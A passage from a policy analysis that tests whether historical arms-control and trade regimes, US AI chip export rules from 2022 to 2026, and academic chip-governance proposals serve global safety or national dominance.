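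Some developing countries call this discriminatory. Zanders wrote in an analysis of Article XI that suppliers had widened the rift between North and South by insisting on separate controls. In November 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) and China again called for the convention's "full, effective and non-discriminatory implementation", especially in international cooperation and assistance.

We can't tell from the Group's missing exit condition whether its controls serve safety or dominance. The Group looks bad on the test of exchange because a country that keeps its safety commitments may still be refused, but joining a treaty doesn't prove that a country is complying with it. Iraq was a member of the NPT when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, and much of that programme used goods that the NSG's guidelines did not yet cover. The NSG responded in 1992 by controlling such goods.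 A supplier that fears similar deception with chemicals might refuse a treaty member for honest reasons.

All members of the Australia Group are bound by the convention, so their own governments can't make the weapons, even though the group's rules, read alone, also seem to restrict only foreigners.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The rich countries that made and used most of these chemicals had to cut first, while developing countries got extra time. The NPT instead gave the leading states the lightest duties. The Montreal Protocol also combined limits on trade with limits at home, as GATT requires of conservation measures.

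The trade limits targeted countries outside the agreement. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled substances from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A country could escape the bans by joining, or without joining if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the agreement's limits and had submitted data to prove it.

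This is close to an ideal exit condition, because it depends on what a country does rather than on who its allies are. A small committee of members examined data from non-members that wanted an exemption. The members also improved the terms by adding exports to a complying non-member, since an earlier version of the clause, which UNEP reproduces, mentioned only imports from one. The rules discouraged technology exports to non-members but exempted technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals, so they did not hold a country back from becoming safer.

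The Montreal Protocol gave poorer members financial help as well as time. Its financial mechanism, listed under Article 10 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), includes a fund that pays the added costs of switching to other chemicals. This form of benefit-sharing directly reduces the danger to the ozone layer.

Under Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), members regularly review the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. Based on these reviews, they can tighten limits on substances the protocol already covers. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The result binds every member, so the United States can't veto a tighter limit on its own industry, whereas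 any of the five nuclear powers can block a change to the NPT.

The protocol may also have suited some producers commercially. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986. One explanation is that it expected to sell the replacements at a higher price, and a worldwide limit would create the market for them. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so it had already made some of the easiest cuts. European producers suspected that their American competitors had substitutes ready and were using the ozone layer as an excuse.

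Their suspicion is similar to the criticism of chip controls, and it may have been partly right about some companies' motives. That doesn't make the protocol a dominance regime, because European companies could sell substitutes too, and the limits protected the ozone layer whoever profited. But the suspicion does weaken the first test, because a leader loses little by giving up a product if it has a better one ready. Similarly, a country whose laboratories had learned to train powerful models with much less compute could accept a cap on training compute without losing much of its lead.

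### Which tests separated the regimes

In the table, "dominance" is short for "points to dominance or to safety through a lead".

| Regime | Restricts its leaders | Outside check | Trigger tied to danger | Access for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | Dominance | Uninformative | Dominance | Dominance |
| NPT, IAEA and NSG | Dominance | Safety, weakly | Safety, mostly | Safety on paper, less so in practice |
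| Chemical Weapons Convention | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Australia Group | Safety, through the convention | Uninformative | Safety | Uninformative |
| Montreal Protocol | Safety, unless substitutes made it cheap | Safety | Safety | Safety |

The trigger test separated COCOM from the other regimes most clearly. COCOM restricted exports to the rival bloc, while the others controlled particular materials or uses, for friends as well as rivals. The test of exchange also separated COCOM from the three treaties, but the Indian exemption and the Australia Group show that an analyst must examine how suppliers behave as well as the promises in the treaty.

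The self-restriction test put the nuclear regime on the same side as COCOM. If the NPT's main purpose is to prevent nuclear war, this result is a false alarm, though an understandable one, because the non-weapon states complain about unequal duties. Academic proposals that copy the nuclear model for AI would have to deal with the same complaint.

The test of who decides did worst. COCOM would have passed a simple version of it, and failed only because of an added question about whether the voters shared an interest in the lead. The question is sensible, but it would be more convincing if it had been added before anyone looked at COCOM's voting rules.

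Two tests sort all the main treaties and COCOM correctly, but the cases are famous, their history was known in advance, and several verdicts required judgement. The result is therefore much weaker evidence for the tests than the odds of getting it by chance suggest. Leaving out the Australia Group and counting the nuclear regime as safety, a worthless test that labelled each regime "safety" or "dominance" by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four regimes right. With four independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least two would do so is about 2 per cent.

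A bigger problem is that COCOM is the only clear case of dominance, and it differs from the three treaties in many ways besides its purpose. Most importantly, the rival never agreed to it, whereas the Soviet Union helped negotiate the NPT and joined the Montreal Protocol. The tests may therefore be detecting whether rivals signed an agreement together rather than whether the leading state wanted safety. A government that acted alone out of a sincere fear of catastrophe could look a lot like COCOM.

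Using these regimes as a check is also somewhat circular. People trust the Montreal Protocol's purpose partly because it restricted the leading producers and let outsiders escape its trade bans, two features that count in a regime's favor under the tests. Independent evidence, such as records of what negotiators said in private, would help.

A fairer trial would include unilateral export controls with different purposes, scored by people who did not know what the tests were meant to find. At least a few would need to be cases in which one country restricted a rival for safety reasons and later evidence confirmed that motive. None of the regimes here is such a case, so we can't tell from them how often the tests would misclassify one country's safety controls as a bid for dominance.

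## Applying the tests to US chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

Officials have rewritten the American chip rules several times under two presidents, and what they kept, added and dropped is evidence of whether the rules serve safety or dominance. It is still too early to check a verdict against history, as one can with COCOM or the Montreal Protocol.

Export law can't restrict a training run inside the United States, so the first verdict for each rule covers all federal policy at the time. "Dominance or a lead" means the evidence suggests either dominance or safety through a lead, without showing which.

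### October 2022: Sullivan's speech and the first rule

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan told a technology conference that the United States had to abandon the old "sliding scale" premise of its export controls, under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he argued, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He added that the restrictions on Russia had shown export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

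The speech is better evidence than most official statements because it was awkward for Sullivan's own government. Antony Blinken denied that the government wanted to impede China's progress, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the largest possible lead.

Sullivan's speech helps less in separating dominance from safety through a lead, because someone who wanted time for careful testing would also prefer a bigger lead. But that person would have reason to say what the time was for, and Sullivan didn't. He described computing as a source of economic growth and a driver of military modernisation. He also included clean energy among the few technologies in which American leadership was "a national security imperative", though there is no obvious catastrophe that a lead in solar panels would prevent. The speech therefore fits dominance somewhat better.

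BIS released the rule on 7 October. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the fastest chips or computers containing them, and BIS would deny applications by default. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment, items for Chinese supercomputers, and help from Americans in making advanced chips in China.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) stated a narrower purpose than Sullivan did. BIS wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence and surveillance. It wrote that China was using such systems to plan military operations, run autonomous equipment and design hypersonic missiles. A few days later, the NZ Herald reported, Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies.

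Only the trigger test gives a useful verdict on this rule, which applied based on a chip's speed and whether it was going to China. BIS's military reasons alone would make that trigger uninformative, but Sullivan had just defended the policy in terms of the size of the American lead, so the verdict is dominance or a lead. BIS also wrote that it would be against American interests for China to be able to make its own advanced chips, and it didn't limit this to chips for weapons.

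The other three tests are uninformative. American developers had no comparable federal duty, but ChatGPT was almost eight weeks from release and hardly any government had begun to regulate frontier models. The rule also had no exit condition, but officials had written it as an emergency measure.

BIS made one promise about who decides: if a multilateral export-control regime adopted controls on the same technology, BIS would use those in place of its own. This gave up almost no authority, because the obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, which works by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia could block new controls.

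The best contrary reading is that BIS meant what it wrote about the Chinese military. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence research, so an American seller may be unable to tell whether a chip will end up in a weapons programme. BIS also had specific cases in mind, since it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work.

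If sellers can't tell civilian buyers from military ones, a countrywide rule makes sense. The military reading also fits one of the exceptions, which allowed case-by-case review of manufacturing equipment for chip factories in China owned by American or allied companies. Those factories were presumably less likely to supply the Chinese army. But this reading explains the rule's countrywide scope better than it explains Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead. It also concerns what one state's armed forces would do with AI, which overlaps only partly with catastrophic risk.

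### October 2023: following the company's headquarters

A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to the other arms-embargoed countries and to a further group, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia, that might pass chips on to China. It also applied the requirement to buyers anywhere in the world based on where they were headquartered. An Emirati company buying chips for Dubai could now expect approval, while a Chinese company's subsidiary there could expect a refusal.

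BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stated its aim as protecting national security by "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military. BIS added that China sought to use AI for its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". That goal concerns relative position, so the trigger again suggests that the aim was dominance or a lead.

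BIS also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology, and BIS quotes the Act in its preambles. An official who writes "leadership" may only be citing the law, so the word is better evidence of what Congress wanted in 2018 than of any particular rule's purpose.

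The result on the first test improves. Five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, President Biden signed the executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. This requirement is only weak evidence of a safety motive, and it is equally consistent with pursuing safety through a US lead or without one.

BIS received and answered 43 comments on the part of the 2022 rule that dealt with chips. Several commenters asked it to consult companies before imposing controls. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a good reason for imposing the controls before consulting companies. But commenters had no power to overrule BIS, so the test of who decides remains uninformative.

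By now BIS had also had a year to write an exit condition, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies regardless of how they behaved. This is only weak evidence that the rules were meant to secure dominance or a lead, because officials may have had no reliable way to check a Chinese company's promises.

The strongest alternative explanation for the new headquarters trigger is that it was needed to prevent diversion. Under a rule tied only to destinations, a Chinese company could have opened a subsidiary in an unrestricted country and bought the chips there. Any government that wanted the original rule to work would have closed that gap, so the change is weak evidence of the rule's purpose. It does show that BIS was restricting companies based on who owned them rather than what they did with the chips.

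### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three country groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out, and the large middle group had caps on chips. Data-centre companies could exceed the caps by meeting strict security standards.

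BIS warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that national security required American "technological leadership in the global AI industry".

The control on model weights covered the dangerous object itself, so its trigger is weak evidence of a safety purpose. The exchange test also weakly supports safety for the middle group of countries, although the conditions dealt more with theft and diversion than with dangerous models, and China could not qualify. Biden's reporting order still applied at home, which is also weak evidence of a safety purpose. Washington made every decision, which doesn't help distinguish safety from dominance.

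The opposing interpretation is that officials wanted to keep the largest clusters in America and allied countries. Carnegie lists the aims as control, promotion and leverage, all of which suit a state seeking dominance.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* notes that the rule was also meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres. The gap in controls on that use remained for another eighteen months.

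### May 2026: Chinese-owned companies abroad

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule created a puzzle about an older requirement:

1. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.
2. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the fastest class of chips, into its new worldwide licence.
3. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

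Exporters could reasonably ask whether a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS replied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS gave clarification as the guidance's only purpose. It added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

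The guidance restated a rule from 2023, so three of the verdicts carry over from that year, and treating them as new evidence would count the same decision twice. The first verdict changed to dominance or a lead because federal policy had changed. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order and was fighting state AI laws, while the voluntary testing agreements with laboratories were only weeks old.

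BIS let the uncertainty last for a year and did nothing about remote access until November 2026. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. This should have alarmed any government that wanted a lead in AI models, whether for safety or for another reason.

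Company lobbying, a shortage of staff or diplomacy could explain the delay. In November 2025 the administration suspended another control, the Affiliates Rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that in exchange China suspended its new export controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. Having just made that trade, the administration may not have wanted to draw attention to another control.

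The leniency towards existing data centres has a more innocent explanation. An order to switch them off at once would have hurt customers with no connection to China, and BIS would have struggled to enforce it abroad.

### November 2026: renting instead of buying

Chinese companies never needed to own restricted chips to use them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export law. A company in Beijing could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

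The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, to comply with an executive order on terminology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the new restrictions would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. In its press release, BIS gave a more modest purpose, to ensure that nobody could get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", and repeated its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

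The licence for data centres works as follows:

1. An exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad.
2. The exporter also knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.
3. The exporter must then apply for a licence, and officials decide case by case.
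4. If the data centre takes on such customers only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must apply instead.

A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the controls. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

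Preventing evasion explains all of this very well. Whatever a ban on sales is for, it makes little sense if the same customer can rent the same chips. The licence requirement by itself therefore doesn't show whether the controls serve safety or national dominance. It also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the United States. The reason for this gap is probably legal convenience, and American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia.

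The exemption for commercial recommender systems is more revealing, because it benefits not only American chipmakers but also Chinese companies in a business where they compete strongly. TikTok's recommender is one of the most successful AI products by a Chinese company. A government that wanted to hold China back in all areas of AI would have had good reason to include recommender systems in the controls.

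This is some evidence that officials were considering dangerous uses, not only competitors. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see how BIS will verify the exemption, because the same chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

### The five countries and the American exclusion

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. BIS justified this by citing the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

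Diversion is a real problem, and the list fits it fairly well. Carnegie had warned in 2025 that smuggling in Southeast Asia had followed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and that a new set of controls would move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Smugglers can always move to countries that aren't yet on the list, which may be why the Secretary has the power to extend it.

The exclusion for American companies applies only if the exporter reports the shipments. Suppose two operators each want 5,000 advanced chips for data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, where both will rent them to local banks. One has a parent company in Texas and the other has a parent in Tokyo. The American-owned operator can get its chips once the exporter meets the reporting requirement, but the Japanese-owned operator needs a licence.

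Even with the exclusion, the Texan company would need the separate licence for data centres to rent to Chinese customers above the limit. The exclusion also makes some sense as a way to prevent diversion, because American prosecutors can reach a parent company in Texas much more easily than one in Tokyo, and the reports give BIS some idea of where the chips are.

A company's nationality is a crude substitute for its compliance record. The charges brought against a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 allege that chips were diverted through an American company. If officials cared only about diversion, they could exempt any operator that passed regular audits, wherever its parent company was based. That would help a Japanese company with a good record and would probably catch more smugglers.

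The goal of keeping AI safe by preserving an American lead doesn't explain the exclusion well either. A Japanese company that rents chips to Malaysian banks doesn't threaten the American lead in frontier models, though it may take business from American cloud companies. Export law did not require BIS to make this exclusion, so it is weak evidence that the rules serve dominance in the sense of market share.

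### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models. No company had ever had to comply with that control, so the repeal changed little in practice. It still matters as evidence because officials chose to delete an existing written control.

Dropping the control on model weights is surprising under either purpose. A government worried about catastrophe would want some control over where people store a dangerous model's weights. A government seeking dominance would want to keep those weights from rivals, and would lose little by leaving an unenforced control in place until it had a better one. It is more likely that the control was dropped because Nvidia and other companies had fought the Diffusion Rule from the start, and because the new administration had promised to get rid of its predecessor's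 rule.

Officials may also have thought they didn't need a standing control on models because they had already restricted Anthropic's by letter in June. Relying on letters would give them more discretion than before. Developers can at least check a published control to see which models it covers, but a letter can arrive three days after a release.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope it gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American authority over chips made in foreign factories depends on that scope. So BIS dropped the part that dealt with the models themselves and kept the part that extends its own reach. One can defend this as necessary for enforcing any chip control, but someone mainly worried about models would not have chosen to keep that part instead of the one on models.

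The repeal also took away a route to more chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country such as Malaysia could have received up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, and twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. These terms were published, though Carnegie thought they should be clearer and should let a country move up into the favoured group. For now, Malaysia has no published way to leave the list of five, however well it polices its resellers.

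BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the controls and might respond with import restrictions, tougher export rules or a lower status in the American system. These threats may well reduce smuggling. A government that saw other countries as partners against a shared danger could also have offered them a share in running the controls.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disown authorship of their own rules, and BIS did so because of a quarrel inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but Commerce did not. AsiaOne reported that White House officials had discussed whether to push out Commerce Secretary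 Howard Lutnick. Trump described one side as wanting to be friendly with China and the other as wanting a "blowup", and said that "they both are acceptable".

Commerce left the rental gap open for a year and a half, and other departments then closed it under Commerce's name, so it makes little sense to look for a single motive. This doesn't affect the test of who decides, which concerns checks from outside the state.

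The timing suggests another explanation. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, in a scandal connected with Megaspeed. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling chips to China, and that policy was now moving towards tighter controls. If she is right, the rule appeared when it did because a key opponent had lost influence, not because of new evidence about the danger.

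The rule also came out three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump had used technology restrictions as pressure before earlier meetings. But none of the meeting's announced outcomes involved relaxing the rule, so there is little sign that he meant to trade it away.

Supporters and reporters have described the rule's purpose differently. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the restrictions to growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. The rule's text partly supports Johnson, since BIS cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Moolenaar did not write the rule, and after years of campaigning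 against China, he would probably praise any restriction in those terms.

### Verdicts on the November rule

**Own developers.** This test points weakly to dominance, mainly because of the exclusion for American companies. The result is not stronger because federal policy at home was more mixed by then. Officials had persuaded OpenAI to delay a wide release and had a voluntary testing process.

**Outside checks.** This test again points weakly to dominance or a lead. BIS used its power under the 2018 Act to skip prior notice and comment, and is taking comments for 60 days after the fact. The best defence is urgency, since a warning would have let Chinese companies rush to sign contracts. But officials had known about the rental gap for years, which makes the lack of any outside check harder to excuse than in 2022.

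The trigger test is uninformative here. A limit on cluster size has some connection to danger, and the exemption for recommender systems counts modestly in favour of safety. But a French company can rent the same chips without any limit. The military justification for a trigger based on nationality applies here as it did in 2022.

**Exchange.** A Chinese company can apply for a licence, and case-by-case review is more open than a presumption of denial, but the company still can't earn access by testing its models or admitting inspectors. The lack of such a route after four years, along with the loss of the Diffusion Rule's terms for partners, suggests that the aim is dominance or a lead. A defender could fairly answer that nobody has yet built a way to verify such commitments inside a Chinese laboratory, but that doesn't explain why Malaysia and Brazil have no published terms.

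### How the pattern changed

| Rule | Restricts own developers | Outside check | Trigger tied to danger | Access for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Uninformative | Uninformative | Dominance or a lead | Uninformative |
| October 2023 | Safety, weakly | Uninformative | Dominance or a lead | Dominance or a lead, weakly |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Safety, weakly | Uninformative | Safety, weakly | Safety, weakly, and only for partners |
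| Guidance, May 2026 | Dominance or a lead | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 |
| November 2026 | Dominance, weakly | Dominance or a lead, weakly | Uninformative | Dominance or a lead |

The trigger column makes the November 2026 rule look better than the first one, although both restrict companies for being Chinese. Most of the difference comes from Sullivan's candour about the US lead. A government can do better on this test by keeping quiet about its lead. This is a weakness of the test, so the better result shouldn't count in the later rule's favour.

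Under both presidents, the US government made every decision alone, the strictest limits depended on nationality, and no Chinese company could earn access by behaving safely. These features were there from the beginning, so anyone who thinks the controls turned from safety to dominance in January 2025 has to explain them.

Policy did change in two ways. First, the Biden administration imposed a reporting requirement on US developers, which the Trump administration removed before building a looser, partly informal system in 2026. Second, Biden's officials kept tightening export controls, whereas Trump's allowed sales of the H20 and H200 in return for a share of the revenue and suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for minerals. A government that relied on a lead in AI for safety would have been very reluctant to make these deals.

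The Biden rules are therefore compatible with seeking safety through a lead, though Sullivan never committed the government to using that lead to proceed cautiously. The policy from mid-2025 to early 2026 fits much better with seeking dominance through market share, or simply wanting revenue. In November 2026 the administration moved partway back towards denying compute to China, but the departments are still divided and January's H200 policy is still in the regulations, so it is too early to call this a settled change of purpose.

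## Applying the tests to academic chip-governance proposals

Researchers can propose a strict limit on American laboratories without giving anything up, but a government that adopted the limit would sacrifice a lot. The verdicts in this section therefore apply to a government that enacts a proposal in full, regardless of what the researchers hoped for.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a package of commitments for the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the same terms. The name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which laid the groundwork for the international nuclear regime. Members would agree to:

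- regulate frontier developers on their own territory, under common standards aimed narrowly at global catastrophes
- share the benefits of frontier AI, especially with members in the Global South, through cheap access to models, computing capacity, help with building local expertise, or cash
- keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models away from states that don't join

O'Keefe designed these parts to support each other. Benefit-sharing compensates members for accepting restrictions, and the limits on outsiders stop non-members from using laxer rules to attract laboratories.

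The plan appears to serve safety under the self-restriction and trigger tests. American laboratories would have to meet the same standards as everyone else, and a model without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the scheme, however well it competed with American products. The plan is weaker on AI that governments develop themselves. O'Keefe admits that states may find such AI harder to regulate than AI from private companies, and that they may be lenient with national champions.

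Members would negotiate the standards together and then write them into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess each other. O'Keefe also wants procedures that check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful states. This is a real outside check, but he expects the export-control part to look at first like a new COCOM, with only allied states voting. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that the controls serve safety, and the evidence would be stronger if states outside the American alliance system joined.

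O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit only democracies. If the plan did so, a Chinese company could never qualify, however safe its models were. He notes that leaving China out would seriously weaken the plan if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. That is a good reason to admit China before it builds that industry, because afterward it would no longer need the chips on offer.

The form of the benefits also matters. O'Keefe considers sharing them a moral imperative, and adds that it would give developing countries an attractive alternative to Chinese technology. A state seeking dominance would readily give subsidised subscriptions to its own companies' models, because this would win those companies customers. It would be less willing to give cash, which the recipient could spend on a competitor's products.

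### The Secure Chips Agreement and the allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a plan that starts with domestic rules. A company might need to submit a risk assessment before a large training run, admit auditors to its data centres and get permission to release the finished model. If it refused, its government could stop it from accumulating advanced chips.

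An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could improve its rules and ask for another assessment.

This would be a loss for a government that understood dominance as market share, because it would give up revenue and influence by turning away rich, friendly buyers over their weak safety rules. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large customers without effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote, to resent losing access. The agreement therefore points to safety on the first and third tests.

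The exit condition is less convincing for China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the hostility between the two powers, China's objections to export controls and the fear of espionage. He would also withhold chips from any state that doesn't take part in the agency. Yet he answers the charge that the agreement would antagonise China by pointing out that it offers a path to looser restrictions. China would have that path from outside the agency only if the agency may certify non-members, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could exempt a non-member that met their limits. The agreement could state in one sentence whether the agency may do so.

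Belfield's other institution, a US-led public-private partnership to build frontier AI, does much worse on the tests. The United States, its allies and large technology companies would pay for a series of giant computing clusters, probably on American soil. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else until a newer generation arrived. Other American laboratories would fall behind the project, but the United States would keep its lead.

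Belfield considers consensus and majority voting for the partnership, but worries that they could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions and notify or consult the other members. Allies would still have some influence because they could withdraw their money, engineers or chipmaking tools. China would have none, and Belfield writes that the project would "continue and deepen" its exclusion from the frontier.

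Belfield defends this with the lead-as-safety argument, and adds that several governments would find it harder than one to hide a reckless training run or plan a surprise attack. To reassure rivals, the project could show them redacted risk assessments and test results. Belfield says it could do this without conceding any advantage. That makes the measure easy to accept but weak evidence of a safety motive, since a state seeking dominance could do the same.

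He ranks the allied project first on five of seven desirable properties, including legitimacy and peacefulness, but he compares it only with a project run by companies and one run by a single nation. He leaves out a joint project with China, which he dismisses as neither feasible nor desirable, so the ranking doesn't show that an American-led project would be more legitimate or peaceful than one that included China.

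### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against trying to win outright, although its title suggests a plan to do so. It predicts that any state close to a lasting monopoly on power through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging its data centres, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

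Some academics propose applying the controls on enriched uranium to AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that identified each advanced chip and its recipient. Officials would visit buyers, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and inspectors would verify the disposal of old ones. New firmware could make a chip stop working outside its permitted country or without regular authorisation. It could also let a chip run existing models but not train new ones.

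Hendrycks and colleagues say their targets are terrorist groups and small "pariah states", which fits a safety purpose. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips to China, and a chip that shuts down when it crosses a border would stop a Chinese translation company as well as a terrorist group. However, they also hope that American controls would encourage China to guard its own chips, just as the United States helped Russia to secure its nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. They therefore treat China as another guardian of dangerous technology, so the border trigger is weak evidence of a safety purpose.

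At home, they want governments to run mandatory tests of whether companies' safeguards can withstand misuse. That points to safety, though they also want the "broader Western world" to remain at the forefront.

The threat of sabotage is a crude outside check. But a government gives up nothing by adopting a strategy that describes what its rivals can already do, so adopting it doesn't show whether the government wants safety or dominance. It would give up much more by formally agreeing with its rivals that neither side will fortify its largest data centres. The paper also recommends this, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A state that planned to dominate would have good reason to refuse such an agreement.

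Buyers with a good record might earn exemptions from licensing if they reported every resale. The exemption would reward them for tracking their chips rather than for training models safely, so the exchange test is uninformative.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee uses a small security processor sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip. The processor can prove facts about the chip's work, such as how much compute a training run used, without revealing the model. It can also block work that breaks a rule. *Part III* of a series on these devices, by Aarne and Petrie (2025), considers how rival states might use them.

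The states would first have to trust the devices. They could design the devices together, or each side could supply its own security processor and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors from several countries would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised chips and the inspectors opened one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised chip.

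The rules could change only with the consent of a small group of states. In the simplest version:

1. Every state in the group signs a new set of rules before any chip will accept it.
2. The rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months.
3. If the group can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

With China in the group, the United States couldn't add a rule that disabled Chinese chips, and no single state could coerce the others by letting the rules expire.

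If states put such devices on all new data-centre chips, all four tests would indicate that the controls serve safety. The same rules would apply to American and Chinese laboratories, and they would depend on the computation rather than the buyer's nationality. A seller could also supply a rival more freely, because the chip itself would block forbidden computations.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the same hardware can serve one state alone. They write that enforcement devices "need not be internationally trustworthy" to enforce unilateral export controls, and they expect that checks on chips sold to distrusted countries may be among the first uses. A government could put the processors only in those chips and sign every rule itself. Honest buyers might welcome a way to prove they were keeping to their licences, but a state seeking dominance would give up nothing under this arrangement.

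Aarne and Petrie also ask whether rivals would keep an agreement that applied to everyone. In their model, a perceived 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could be enough to persuade both sides to keep it. A simplified version shows how this depends on a state's purpose. Give the current balance of power a value of 1, and give losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose that a state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and that it values winning at W:

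value of breaking the agreement = (1 − chance of catastrophe) × 0.75 × W

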